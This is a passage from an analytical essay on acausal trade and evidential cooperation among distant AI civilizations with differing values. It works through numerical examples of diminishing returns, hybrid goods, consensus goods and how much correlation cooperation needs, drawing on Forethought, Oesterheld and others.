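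Both AIs can still gain from the trade if each is somewhat less efficient than the other at making the other's product. At t = 36, if each were 80% as efficient, L would still get 115 and S about 11.4. If each were only 50% as efficient, L would get 96 and would do better without this trade.

Weak correlation is a bigger problem, because the table assumes that each AI can count on the other. At t = 36, L gives up 36 units to get 64, so the trade is worthwhile for L only if taking part makes S at least 56 percentage points more likely to take part. S gives up 4 units of value to get 6, so it needs a difference of at least 67 points. If the difference were only 33 points, L could still give 1 unit in exchange for 5 from S, but each would expect to gain less than 1%. No other exchange would give either of them an expected gain of more than 2%.

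### Local and universe-wide returns

The trade is no longer worthwhile if S's returns depend on how much of its good exists in the whole universe. Suppose that S's value is the square root of that total. Without trade it has 100 units and a value of 10, as before. The two regions contain 200 units, so L gains only if S's good gets fewer than 100 of them, and S gains only if its good gets more than 100. This is true however steeply S's returns fall. When both AIs care only about totals, they are in the same position as the monarchs. Most of Treutlein's results do not apply to values of this kind, because he usually assumes that value adds up region by region.

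Universe-wide diminishing returns still allow one kind of trade, over risk. Suppose S's region will turn out to contain either 200 units or nothing, with equal probability. S's expected value is then half of √200, or about 7.1. If L always gives S's good 75 units, and S gives L's good whatever it has, S gets √75, or about 8.7, for certain. L expects 25 + 100 = 125 units instead of 100, and because its value is linear in resources, the risk doesn't matter to it. This works only if S keeps to the policy when its region turns out to be rich. The trade is also of little use when many civilizations hold S's values and their luck is independent, because their good and bad luck will largely cancel out. The remaining risk is shared, such as uncertainty about how often S's values arise.

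It therefore matters which real values have *local* diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit spent in a region adds less value, however much exists in other regions. Many values that look satiable do not have them. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers values with an upper limit on how good the universe as a whole can be. Because one civilization makes so little difference to the whole universe, these values are almost exactly linear over the range it can affect. If 500 civilizations already spend 100 units each on S's good, and S cares about the square root of the total, the hundredth unit that another civilization adds is worth only 0.1% less than the first.

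*No Easy Eutopia* contrasts these universe-wide values with values that limit how much good one's own civilization can do. An AI with values of the second kind could satisfy them at home and have galaxies to spare. It might sell those galaxies to a neighbour, but it would have no reason to give them to strangers beyond the horizon, because its values are not universe-wide.

S's original values avoid both problems because S cares about every region but wants only a moderate amount in each. Someone might similarly want every galaxy to contain some music, some wilderness or a memorial to the dead, and care much less about adding more. Such values are coherent but somewhat peculiar, because their holder has to decide what counts as a region. Two regions with 100 units each are worth 20 to S, but they would be worth only √200, or about 14, if S treated them as one region. An AI that couldn't justify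 its boundaries might, on reflection, stop caring about them.

An agent that values diversity has local diminishing returns only if it wants each region to be diverse in itself. *Acausal trade*, a 2017 post from a series by Stuart Armstrong, gives the example of an agent who counts unique flourishing humans, so that identical copies add less. If a copy in another galaxy is as redundant as one next door, this agent's returns diminish across the whole universe. The post describes values that add up the amount of some good as particularly easy to trade with, since a partner just has to make more of it. That makes it easy to know how to help L, but however much of a region L gets, it will still want the rest.

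The gains from trade are clearest when one AI wants only a protected minimum in each region. Suppose that M, an AI with 100 units, wants 10 units of its good in every region and has no use for more. Without trade, M gets 10 and leaves 90 units idle, while L gets 100. If each region reserves 10 units for M's good and the rest goes to L's, M gets 20 and L gets 180. M loses nothing by giving up its other 90 units, so any positive correlation between its choice and L's is enough for it to take part. L gives up 10 units to get 90, which is worthwhile if its taking part raises the probability that M does too by more than about 11 percentage points.

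An AI can run out of useful things to do even if its values have no built-in limit. Oesterheld's suffering reducer may care equally about every instance of suffering, but once her region contains almost none, more resources do little for her. Creating suffering beings so that she could help them would defeat her purpose. An expansionist AI with her values would have billions of galaxies with few beings to help, so it could give away nearly everything, keeping only what it needs to prevent suffering from returning. This may be the most realistic case of local diminishing returns, because it doesn't depend on how anyone draws boundaries.

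### Different places and kinds of matter

Even two AIs with linear values can gain from trade if they get more value from different resources. Suppose each AI controls a region with 50 units of rock and 50 units of gas. The first AI gets 2 units of value from each unit of rock and 1 from each unit of gas, while the second gets 1 from rock and 2 from gas. Without trade, each gets 100 + 50 = 150. If the first gets all the rock in both regions and the second gets all the gas, each has 200, a gain of 33%. If the ratio is 10 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, the gain is 82%.

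Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, lists such differences as reasons why groups would keep trading even with very advanced technology. One group might want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from their stars, another might want to preserve particularly beautiful parts of the cosmos, and a third might care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies. In one example, people with fairly conventional values turn the Milky Way into their utopia and total utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy, which brings both groups very close to the best future they could have. The groups in the essay can bargain with one another. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes such exchanges as ones that leave both parties feeling that the world is a better place, or that they have better met their moral obligations.

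Some of these trades would not work between civilizations that can never meet. If people care specifically about the Milky Way, an AI 200 billion light years away can't help them, because it can't reach the Milky Way. Their preference has to apply to a type of place that also exists elsewhere. If they wanted every civilization's home galaxy to be a pleasant place to live, distant utilitarians could set aside their own home galaxies for this and lose only about one galaxy in 20 billion. If each group ran half of all civilizations, the compromise would roughly double what each achieved.

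An acausal compromise could use the difference between living and dead matter, since an AI anywhere can tell an inhabited planet from a barren one. A paperclip maximizer values both only as sources of metal, while other AIs may value the inhabited planet far more. If living worlds contained a millionth of the usable matter in a region, sparing them all would reduce the number of paperclips the maximizer could make there by a millionth.

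### Early and late use

Returns seem to differ even more over time. Sandberg and colleagues call the strategy of waiting for the universe to cool aestivation, after the dormancy of some animals in hot weather. Irreversibly changing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid many irreversible steps, but correcting errors still requires some. The background radiation is now at about 3 kelvin and will level off at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. Each joule would then allow far more irreversible operations than it does today, hence the 10³⁰-fold gain in computation. By this reckoning, Earth's mass and energy could power more computation in the far future than the observable universe could today. It might also make sense to start computing earlier, after about 270 billion years, when the temperature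 reaches 10⁻⁸ kelvin and quantum effects replace heat as the main limit on error correction.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the assumption behind waiting, which is that a computer has to dump its disorder into the background radiation. If it did, it would need less energy when that radiation was colder. But the universe is full of matter that is out of equilibrium, and an engine running between a hot object and a cooler one can power error correction and leave the resulting disorder in the cooler object. Each bit of order used up erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the background radiation. Waiting would therefore gain an AI nothing until it controlled all the matter it could reach and had run that matter down to a uniform temperature. The same reasoning applies to other work, such as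 rearranging galaxies as art.

Bennett and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. They built an explicit model of an effect that the original paper had described informally, and Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized his case fairly. They accept that waiting would be worthwhile once all the matter had reached equilibrium, but they don't know whether this would still hold in a more realistic model of the cosmos. They also find that the cooling sky gives a civilization another reason to seize as much matter as possible, even matter that is already inert, because the civilization can use it to enclose radiation and exploit later temperature differences.

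The dispute matters less for acausal compromise than the size of the number suggests. Suppose that a patient AI gets m times as much value from a unit of energy used late as from one used early, while an impatient AI values only early use. If both can use all their energy at either time, they have nothing to trade, even if m is 10³⁰, just like the monarchs with their steel. For every unit the patient AI burns early for the impatient AI, it needs at least one unit saved for it in return, so the impatient AI gives up at least as much early energy as it gains.

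An impatient AI and a patient one can trade if some resources are available only early and others only late. Starlight that escapes before anyone can store it is an early resource, and a galaxy that probes take billions of years to reach is a late one. Suppose each AI controls a region with 20 early units and 80 late ones. The impatient AI values only the early units, while the patient one values a late unit m times as much as an early one. Without trade, the impatient AI gets a value of 20 and the patient one gets 20 + 80m. If the early units in both regions serve the impatient AI's values and the late units serve the patient AI's, the impatient AI gets 40 and the patient one gets 160m. The impatient AI doubles its value. The patient one gains 60% if m is 1, as Bennett and colleagues' argument suggests for the present era, 95% if m is 10, and still only about 100% if m is 10³⁰.

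Impatient partners may be rare, though. Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilizations to be patient because they face fewer dangers, can slow down or pause their minds while they wait, and would not have begun such long projects if they cared only about the near future. A distant AI would also find it hard to benefit an impatient partner. Such a partner usually wants benefits soon after its own present, but civilizations arise at different times. The AI would have to know whether its partner cares about an early cosmic era, the first years of every civilization, or only its own lifetime. In the last case, the AI could do nothing for it.

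### Goods that serve two values at once

So far, each unit of resources has served only one AI's values. A hybrid good serves two or more AIs' values at once. If one agent wants staples and the other wants green objects, as in *Acausal trade*, both can make green staples. Forethought gives the example of a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which would please both people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom.

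Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two partners with linear values gain only a limited amount even from a perfect hybrid. If each controls one galaxy, the hybrid can at most double the value each gets, from one galaxy's worth to two. A hundredfold gain would require a good that was nearly ideal for 100 different value systems at once, and according to the essay, such a good probably doesn't exist in most cases.

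The same ceiling applies to the trades in rock and gas and in early and late energy. If the partners have unequal resources, the ceiling is higher for the poorer one. A partner with 1% of the combined resources could gain up to a hundredfold, while the others together could gain only about 1%. The ceiling also applies to values that aren't linear, since S could at most go from 10 to 20 in the two-region example. Values differ in how many resources they need to get close to the ceiling. M reaches its ceiling with a tenth of the resources, leaving L with 180 out of a possible 200. Two linear AIs that want different goods from the same matter can both approach their ceilings only if they find a hybrid.

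A hybrid good benefits two equal partners only if it gives each more than half as much value per unit as their favourite good. If it provides 70%, each gets 140 from the two regions instead of 100, but at 40% each gets only 80 and does better alone. *No Easy Eutopia* gives a reason to expect a low percentage. For any linear value, some arrangement of matter is the most efficient, and the ideal future contains as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement might be as large as a planet or as small as a brief experience running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If almost every other arrangement is far less efficient, a hybrid good is unlikely to come close to the best for either partner.

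The direct evidence for such large differences is thin. In one survey cited in *No Easy Eutopia*, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People's memories of their own lives are weak evidence of what an AI could build from a galaxy. The theoretical argument is stronger. There are so many ways to arrange matter that two independently chosen goals are very unlikely to share a nearly ideal one. Paperclips are a partial exception, because a paperclip maximizer might not care what colour they are.

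Agents with similar values may make worse trading partners than agents with very different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but are devoted to different gods, while Claudia mainly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so each probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia. This is a problem for an acausal compromise if the AIs that reason most alike also tend to have similar goals, because the most strongly correlated partners might then want the same matter for slightly different purposes.

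Hybrids become harder to design with more partners, but they can be worth making even if each partner values them less. *Acausal trade* notes that staples combine well with green and with blue, although green and blue conflict. Suppose three AIs with 100 units each want staples, green objects and blue objects. If they make 150 green staples and 150 blue ones, the staple lover has 300 instead of 100 and the other two have 150 each. With 1,000 equal partners, a good would be worth making if it gave each partner just over 0.1% of the value of their favourite, so goods that all of them want a little can be very important.

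### Which values would control most resources

It therefore matters whether an AI's partners mostly resemble L or M. If anyone deliberately decides how to use cosmic resources, Forethought expects most of them to go to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns. This can happen within a single agent. In a model from Forethought's later essay, a person gets √x units of value from spending x dollars on basic comforts and 0.025y from spending y dollars on simulations of herself. After the first $400 spent on comforts, each further dollar adds more value if spent on simulations, so she spends the rest on those. Comforts take 4% of her money if she has $10,000 and a negligible share if she has $100 trillion. An aligned AI might likewise satisfy its makers' ordinary wants with a few star systems and use the remaining galaxies for whatever they always want more of.

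Linear preferences don't have to be altruistic. Forethought mentions people who might want ever more copies of themselves or shrines to their own image, or who would collect galaxies for their own sake. Great wealth also doesn't automatically make people generous. The essay estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what their fortunes could earn. This is evidence only about altruism, because the other 94% may be going to preferences that are satiable, linear or something in between.

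Resources may also pass from one group to another. Forethought expects people with diminishing returns to avoid risky bets, such as trading secure resources near Earth for a larger claim on distant space that aliens may already occupy. People with linear values would accept such bets and could end up with most of the territory. A similar selection probably applies between civilizations, because an AI with linear values always wants another galaxy, while one content with a little in its own region expands mainly for security.

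Forethought therefore considers mutual gains especially unlikely if most views are linear and do not discount the future. This is plausible for trades between two linear values, but a few partners like S would still make some trade worthwhile. Suppose there are 100 regions of 100 units each, 99 of them run by AIs with linear values and one by S. Without trade, each linear AI gets 100 and S gets 10. If every region instead sets aside 0.25 units for S's good, and S divides the rest of its own region equally among the other 99 AIs, then S gets 100 × √0.25, or 50, and each linear AI gets about 100.8.

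This trade also requires less correlation than the one between L and S alone. A linear AI gives up 0.25 units to get about 1, and S gives up 9.5 units of value to get 49.5. Both do better if helping makes their partners at least 25 percentage points more likely to help in return. Finnveden's guess of one third for relative correlation would be enough, but one twentieth would not. Under the trade, the linear AIs would use 99.75% of their matter as they had planned, and S would give them 99.75% of its own.

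## Spending resources on goods that many civilizations want

AIs with linear values change their plans so little in these trades because they want different goods, and matter that one of them uses is worthless to the rest. Now suppose that all 1,000 civilizations in the common example also value another good at 0.01 per unit, wherever it exists. No AI acting alone would make this consensus good, because its own goods would give it a hundred times as much value for the same resources. But if all 1,000 AIs spend everything they have on it, each gets 1,000 × 0.01, or 10 units of value, for every unit of resources it gives up. To do as well with hybrid goods, the AIs would have to find one that served ten different values almost perfectly.

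### Moral public goods

A public good is something that people benefit from whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as clean air. A moral public good is one that people value for moral reasons, even if they never use it themselves, such as the relief of poverty in a distant country. Paul Christiano introduced the term in *Moral public goods* (2020), using a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about her own. If she gives a dollar to a peasant, the peasant's gain is worth only 10,000/1,000,000, or 1%, as much to her as the dollar, so she keeps it. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble and gives it to the peasants, she still loses only one dollar, but the peasants receive a thousand, and their gain is worth ten times as much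 to her as the dollar she lost. The common example uses the same ratios.

Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who observed in 1962 that people might gladly pay to reduce poverty if they knew others would too.

Whether pooling is worthwhile depends on how many people take part and how strongly they prefer their own projects. *Effective altruism and free riding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two donors with $1,000 each. One favours AI safety research and the other nature conservation. Both consider work on climate change two thirds as valuable as their own cause, and neither cares much about the other's. If both give to climate change instead, each gets 33% more value. A third donor in the same position would raise the gain to 100%. (The post gives 50%, but $3,000 spent on something two thirds as valuable is worth $2,000, twice what each donor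 could achieve alone.) A commenter objected that people often think their own cause is ten times better than the next best, in which case even four donors would do better separately. But a thousand civilizations with that preference could each get a hundred times as much value by pooling.

### Three ways to spend $100 trillion

Forethought's model of a person who buys comforts and simulations of herself also includes a consensus good, which the essay calls consensium. This is whatever best satisfies the values that everyone shares, perhaps new civilizations full of flourishing people. Her utility is

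u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what she spends on comforts, y is what she spends on simulations of herself, and g is the total everyone spends on consensium. She values a dollar's worth of simulations five billion times as much as a dollar's worth of consensium. The world has $100 trillion to spend, and Forethought compares three ways of controlling that money.

Suppose first that one person owns everything. She spends $400 on comforts, which brings the utility of an extra dollar's worth, 1/(2√x), down to 0.025. She spends the rest on simulations and buys no consensium.

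If 10 billion people each have $10,000 and decide separately, the same reasoning leads each of them to spend $400 on comforts and $9,600 on simulations.

Suppose these 10 billion people can make a binding agreement to act alike. For every dollar one of them spends on consensium, the others each spend one too, so the total rises by $10 billion. That is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to each person, which is twice the value of a dollar's worth of simulations. Comforts are still better at first, but the value of another dollar of comforts, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.05 when x reaches $100. Each person therefore spends $100 on comforts and $9,900 on consensium.

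| Who decides | Comforts | Simulations of oneself | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The agreement raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. It works only because so many people take part. With 4 billion people, a pooled dollar would be worth 0.02 to each of them, less than a dollar spent on simulations, so they would spend nothing on consensium.

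It also needs enforcement. Someone who kept her $10,000 while everyone else paid would have a utility of 755, because her own $9,900 would add only about 0.00000005 to what she gets from consensium. If everyone reasons like this, they all end up back at 260. Governments usually solve such problems with taxes, and Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts could replace them. In one of its models, 1,000 people value a shared good at 1% of their own goods, and each may sign a contract to pay $1 toward it, which takes effect only if 90% of them sign. Each signer would then get $9 worth of value for $1. But in the equilibrium Forethought calculates, the contract takes effect only about a third of the time, because each person is tempted to let the others reach the threshold without her.

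### The same good without contact

Civilizations that never meet can't tax one another or sign contracts. In Forethought's ECL version of the argument, correlation does the work of the contract. If an AI spends a unit of resources on its own goods, that is evidence that similar agents do the same, but the AI gains only from those who want what it wants. If it spends the unit on a consensus good, the same evidence suggests that many others are making that good too, and the AI values all of it. Forethought measures the advantage with a ratio:

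multiplier = (correlated agents who share the consensus value) / (correlated agents who share the own value)

Strictly, each agent should count in proportion to its correlation with the AI. The return on each unit the AI gives up is the multiplier times the value of the consensus good relative to the AI's own goods, and the AI should switch if this return is greater than 1. In the common example, the multiplier is 1,000 with perfect correlation, so a relative value of 0.01 gives a return of 10.

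As in the donation game, a perfectly correlated agent has nothing to gain by free-riding. The person in Forethought's model could choose only between 260 and 505. Subtler ways of cheating fail for the same reason. Forethought worries that people who expect a contract might change their own preferences to avoid being asked to contribute to something they no longer wanted. An AI that did this under ECL would have evidence that its partners were doing it too, and nobody would produce the good.

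Agents who aren't correlated with the AI can enjoy the consensus good without contributing to it. This free-riding does less harm than it would if AIs helped each civilization separately, because a unit of a consensus good counts for every participant, and nobody needs to know who the participants are. But non-participants don't add to the supply. If only 100 of the 1,000 civilizations take part, the multiplier is 100 and the switch just breaks even.

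Choosing the weights is difficult, but the choice also matters much less here. If all partners have equal weight, the compromise utility function assigns 10 (1,000 × 0.01) to a unit of the consensus good and 1 to a unit of any AI's own goods. Unequal weights lead to the same decision as long as no partner has more than 1% of the total weight.

By this argument, even a sole ruler of Earth would switch to buying consensium. In the first of Forethought's three cases, the owner of everything bought none because nobody else was there to match her spending, but she may have counterparts elsewhere. Suppose 10 billion planets had rulers as rich as she is, their decisions were perfectly correlated, and each wanted simulations only of herself. Each dollar she spent on consensium would again accompany a total of $10 billion in spending, including her own, so she would keep $100 for comforts and spend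 the rest on consensium. How widely people on Earth shared power would therefore matter much less. An AI that had taken control of its whole region would be in the ruler's position.

Forethought's ratio assumes that all agents have equal resources. An AI with a large share of the total has less to gain from compromise, because its partners can add proportionally less to what it already has. If one AI controlled a tenth of the group's resources, the group could spend at most ten times as much as that AI could alone. The AI would therefore refuse to switch to any good that it valued at less than 0.1 per unit.

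### How much correlation the switch requires

Let c be the amount by which an AI's decision to switch raises the probability that each of its partners switches. In the common example, the AI can expect 1 + 999c units of the consensus good for each unit it gives up, counting the one it makes itself. If it values the good at 0.01, the switch is worthwhile when

0.01 × (1 + 999c) > 1

so c must be greater than about 10%. If it values the good at only 0.0005, even perfect correlation gives a return of 0.5, and it should never switch.

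| Value of the consensus good per unit | Return if all 1,000 switch | Correlation needed with 1,000 civilizations | Correlation needed with 1 million civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.9% | 0.01% |
| 0.002 | 2 | 50% | 0.05% |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | Never worthwhile | 0.2% |

An AI with linear values should devote its whole region either to its own goods or to the widely wanted good. If it values the widely wanted good at 0.01 and puts c at 9%, it expects a return of 0.91 and should make only its own goods. At 11%, it expects 1.11 and should make none of its own goods. If it is unsure about c, only its average estimate matters. An AI that thinks c is equally likely to be 0 or 30% should act as if c were 15% and switch completely, even though this carries a 50% chance of getting only a hundredth of the value it could have had.

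How selfish an AI is can also stop mattering. With high enough correlation, an AI that values the consensus good at 0.01 uses its galaxies the same way as one that values it at 0.9. Forethought therefore suggests worrying less about how much people prioritize their shared goals and more about what those goals are.

The last column of the table might suggest that even the slightest correlation is enough in a large enough universe. Oesterheld makes a similar point about superrational cooperation: if an agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more of them to do so. He isn't worried that some agents might do the opposite of what the AI does, because negative correlations can't accumulate in the same way. If A does the opposite of B, and B does the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing.

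However, the table leaves out AIs that want the same own goods and would give them up too, and a larger universe probably contains more of them. Suppose a fraction s of all civilizations share the AI's own goods and have an average correlation of a with it, while the rest have an average correlation of b. If all of them value the consensus good, Forethought's multiplier becomes

1 + ((1 − s)/s) × b/a

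The condition for switching no longer depends on the number of civilizations. If one civilization in a thousand shares the AI's own goods, the condition is the same as in the common example, except that the relative correlation b/a replaces c. For a good worth 0.01, the relative correlation must be above 10%. Finnveden's guess of one third gives a return of about 3.3 for that good. A relative correlation of one twentieth gives about 0.5, so the AI would switch only for a good worth at least 0.02.

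Forethought suggests that the multiplier for consensus goods could exceed 10³⁰. Finnveden used a formula of the same form and guessed an increase of at most tenfold. The estimates differ mainly because Finnveden already places some value on what aliens make for themselves, so he has less to gain if they make something else, while the person in Forethought's example places no value on simulations of anyone else.

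A multiplier of 10³⁰ requires that hardly any correlated agent shares the AI's own goods. This could be true if those goods are tied to a place or an individual. For example, if an AI wants paperclips only in its own region but wants a consensus good to exist everywhere, no other agent can share its interest in those particular paperclips, so the multiplier grows with the size of the universe. For an AI that wants paperclips anywhere, the multiplier depends on how common such AIs are and how much more strongly they correlate with one another than with everyone else. If an AI correlates *only* with near-copies that share its goals, b is zero and the multiplier is 1, however diverse the universe is. Oesterheld is skeptical of this possibility, while Forethought's authors disagree among themselves about how closely goals and decision procedures go together, and so about the size of the multiplier.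 The formula allows a multiplier of 10³⁰, but that figure is not much use as an estimate.

There is also little evidence about how much different agents value the goods they all want. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) considers relative values between one millionth and 1 quite plausible for people, but is more doubtful about smaller ones, partly because a preference that weak may be indistinguishable from none. Present-day agreement could also be misleading. People with very different worldviews want health, wealth and autonomy, but Forethought points out that these are useful for many other ends, so the overlap in what people ultimately value may be small.

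A strict paperclip maximizer values only paperclips, so the argument gives it no reason to switch. The other 999 AIs also couldn't gain by trading with it. For each unit of resources it spent on their consensus good, it would want them to spend at least one unit on paperclips, and they could have used that unit to make the consensus good themselves. The argument therefore applies to a misaligned AI only if it wants, even weakly, something that many others want.

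### Values that are not linear

Forethought tried several other utility functions and found that coordination never reduced spending on consensus goods, but the size of the effect varied enormously. Forethought also warns that it may have overlooked a common kind of preference.

Diminishing returns on an AI's own goods generally make the switch easier. Suppose each AI in the common example has 100 units of resources and gets a value of √x from spending x units on its own goods, while the consensus good is still worth 0.01 per unit. The hundredth unit spent on its own goods adds only about 0.05, so the AI starts spending on the consensus good once c reaches about 0.4%. If c is 10%, the AI keeps about a quarter of a unit for its own goods and spends the rest on the consensus good.

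If the consensus good also has diminishing returns, the AI divides its resources more evenly. Suppose the good's value is 0.01√g, where g is the total that the 1,000 civilizations spend on it. AIs that ignore ECL would each spend about a ten-millionth of their resources on the good. With a correlation of 10% they would spend about 0.1%, with one third about 1%, and with perfect correlation about 9%. There is no minimum correlation below which spending stops, because the first units of the good are so valuable that even a weakly correlated AI makes some. A single AI that owned everything would spend 0.01%, a thousand times the share that separate AIs would spend without coordination, because it would be closer to satisfying its own wants. Forethought derives the same ranking for every utility function of the form xᵃ + kgᵇ with k above 0 and exponents between 0 and 1: separate owners without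 coordination spend least on the consensus good, one owner spends more, and many coordinated owners spend most.

This ranking can change if the AI wants only a fixed amount of its own goods. Suppose each of the 1,000 AIs gets 1 unit of value per unit of resources spent on its own goods, up to 10 units, and nothing after that. Even without a compromise, each AI would spend its other 90 units on a consensus good that it values at 0.0005 per unit. A compromise could affect only the first 10 units, and the AIs would still spend those on their own goods because the consensus good is worth so little to them. Together they would spend 10,000 of their 100,000 units this way, whereas one AI that owned everything would spend only 10. Concentrated ownership would then produce more of the consensus good than coordination.

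Coordination has no effect on an AI that always devotes a fixed share of its resources to shared goals. People seem to behave somewhat like this, since they rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that some charities are far more effective than they thought. The same pattern results if the parts of a person that want private and shared things bargain over her budget and get the same kind of returns from spending. But as Forethought observes, such a person cares about how much *she* spends on the shared good, not how much of it exists in total, so for her it is hardly a public good. An AI like this wouldn't have universe-wide values about the good, and ECL would give it no reason to make more.

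The shared part's share of the budget may also change with wealth. If the private part has logarithmic returns and the shared part has linear returns, the Nash bargaining solution gives the shared part about 76% of a budget of 100 units and about 98% of a budget of 10²⁰. People's charitable giving is therefore a poor guide to what an AI with billions of galaxies would do, even if the AI made decisions the same way.

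### Bad goods and narrower coalitions

A consensus good is not necessarily worth having. The partners gain by their own values, but others may find those values worthless or repugnant. Forethought's examples are leaving large areas of space as nature preserves, which it considers to have no value, and punishing wrongdoers excessively, which it considers worse than private consumption.

In the common example, suppose 300 AIs value such punishment at 0.01 per unit. If their choices are perfectly correlated, each gets a return of 3 by switching to it. Another AI with the same resources as each of them, which dislikes the punishment by 0.01 per unit, would lose 3 units of value for every unit it could make for itself. The switch would leave it worse off than when the 300 AIs were making things that only they cared about.

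A compromise that included everyone would prevent this. If the other 700 AIs all disliked the punishment as much as the 300 liked it, its total weight would be 3 − 7 = −4, and no partner would produce it. The danger comes from coalitions that exclude those who object. Forethought doesn't expect this danger to outweigh the benefits, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. It also warns that a group with shared goals may be easier to threaten with something its members all hate. Agents who care mainly about preventing bad outcomes would bear much of that risk and get less of the benefit.

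If only humans coordinate, they might fill galaxies with humanlike minds, even if other kinds of minds could have better lives. Forethought expects acausal coordination to have less of this bias, because aliens with other biologies would be less inclined to favour humanlike minds. But civilizations capable of ECL may share biases, such as valuing growth or survival for its own sake.

Some AIs may also gain more by coordinating with a smaller group. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values benefits to her nation 0.01 times as much as simulations of herself, and consensium 0.0001 times as much. If a billion of the world's 10 billion people belong to her nation and share her preferences, coordinating with them gives her a return of 10 million, while coordinating with everyone gives her 1 million. In general, she does better in the smaller group if its size times the value she places on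 its good exceeds the same product for the larger group.

*The value of moral diversity* suggests that a larger population can make such narrow deals more likely, but its example doesn't work. Ten people, each from a different nation, value their own nation's glory at 0.8 and hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, at 0.11. They coordinate on hedonium because it gives each of them 10 × 0.11 = 1.1, which is more than 0.8. Forethought says that 20 people, two from each nation, would prefer to coordinate on national glory. But that would give each of them 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, whereas hedonium would give them 20 × 0.11 = 2.2. Doubling every group doubles both returns, so the choice depends on each group's share of the population. If the original ten people came from five nations, two from each, they would choose national glory.

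Suppose the 1,000 AIs fall into ten groups of 100, and each group has a good of its own that its members value at 0.2. With perfect correlation, making the group's good gives each AI a return of 20, compared with 10 for the good that all 1,000 want, so the AIs do better by their own values if they abandon the wider good.

Partial correlation can make the narrower good the better choice even in much smaller groups. If each group has only 20 members, its good gives a return of 20 × 0.2, or 4, which is less than the wider good's 10. But if an AI is perfectly correlated with its own group and only 20% correlated with the other 980 AIs, the wider good's return falls to 0.01 × (20 + 196), or about 2.2, and the narrower one is better. An AI that correlates mainly with those who share its values may still join a compromise, but it will tend to choose goods that appeal to agents like itself. Treutlein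 expects the possibility of smaller coalitions to make ECL harder to implement, since each AI must work out which coalition to join and cannot ask the others.

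## What an AI could know about distant civilizations' values

The calculations for consensus goods assumed that the AI knew how many civilizations wanted a good and how much they valued it. It would have to estimate both for civilizations it can never observe, but even poor estimates could justify a switch. In the common example, an AI that values a good at 0.01 per unit might think there is a 20% chance that the other 999 civilizations value it equally and an 80% chance that none value it at all. With perfect correlation, the AI can expect about 200 units of the good for each unit of resources it gives up, which is a return of 2. It would break even if the probability that the others value the good were about 10%. If its decision to switch made each interested partner only 33 percentage points more likely to switch, that probability would have to be about 30% for the AI to break even.

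### Whose values count

An AI has reason to serve a value system only if some of the agents who hold it take part in the compromise and can benefit from outside help. Oesterheld breaks this down into five conditions. The agents must have universe-wide values, stand to gain from the compromise, and care about the state of the world, not just about their own minds or conduct. Other participants must be able to work out what these agents want and have the power to provide it.

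In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, only 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, while 44.1% favoured an ethics of duty or virtue. People who think mainly in terms of duties can still meet the condition about the state of the world, because few people care only about their own conduct. A distant AI can't keep other people's promises for them, but someone who would never commit murder usually also wants fewer murders to happen, and the AI can help with that.

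The Namuhs, who care only about their own kind, are ineligible for acausal compromise because nobody outside their part of the multiverse can produce what they want. Even an AI with a galaxy full of computers couldn't help them, because they don't care about simulated Namuhs. A small change in their values would make them eligible. If they cared about all conscious beings but thought very few species were conscious, they would value the welfare of any species that met their criteria, wherever it lived.

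Oesterheld's advanced math maximizers do care about the whole multiverse, but they need no help. They want interesting new mathematics, and once one of them knows a result, finding it again elsewhere adds nothing. They are also the best mathematicians anywhere, so they will probably discover most of what an AI could discover for them, and the AI can't ask which results they lack. Agents who know that nobody can help them also have less reason to join a compromise in which they give resources away. An expansionist AI could reasonably leave both species out of its calculations.

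Eligibility for the compromise doesn't depend on moral merit. Oesterheld imagines twenty pure sadists who play the donation game for hours of torture instead of dollars. If they think alike, they should cooperate, and will get more hours by doing so. Young children and most animals don't reason about correlated choices, so their wishes get no weight of their own. They benefit only if some participants care about them, as many humans do.

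Only some of the eligible agents' preferences are relevant. For example, many people who favour legalizing cannabis would be uncomfortable if their spouse or daughter smoked it regularly. A distant AI doesn't affect their families, so it should consider only what they want for societies in general. According to construal level theory, a psychological account of how people think about remote things, such preferences tend to be more abstract and focus on central features. That should make them easier to satisfy from a rough description.

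The AI must also decide whether to go by what agents want now or by what they would want if they knew more. If a thirsty woman asks for a glass of water that she doesn't know is poisoned, most people would refuse to give it to her. But an AI that corrects other agents' values can easily replace them with its own. Oesterheld, who cares mainly about preventing suffering, admits that he might be tempted to think nature lovers would change their minds if they learned more about the suffering of wild animals. They might decide that he would agree with them if he spent more time contemplating nature. An AI that corrects others' values in this way has evidence that others are doing the same to its values. It should therefore make only the corrections that the other agents would accept, though it would have to guess which ones those are.

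### Inferring values without contact

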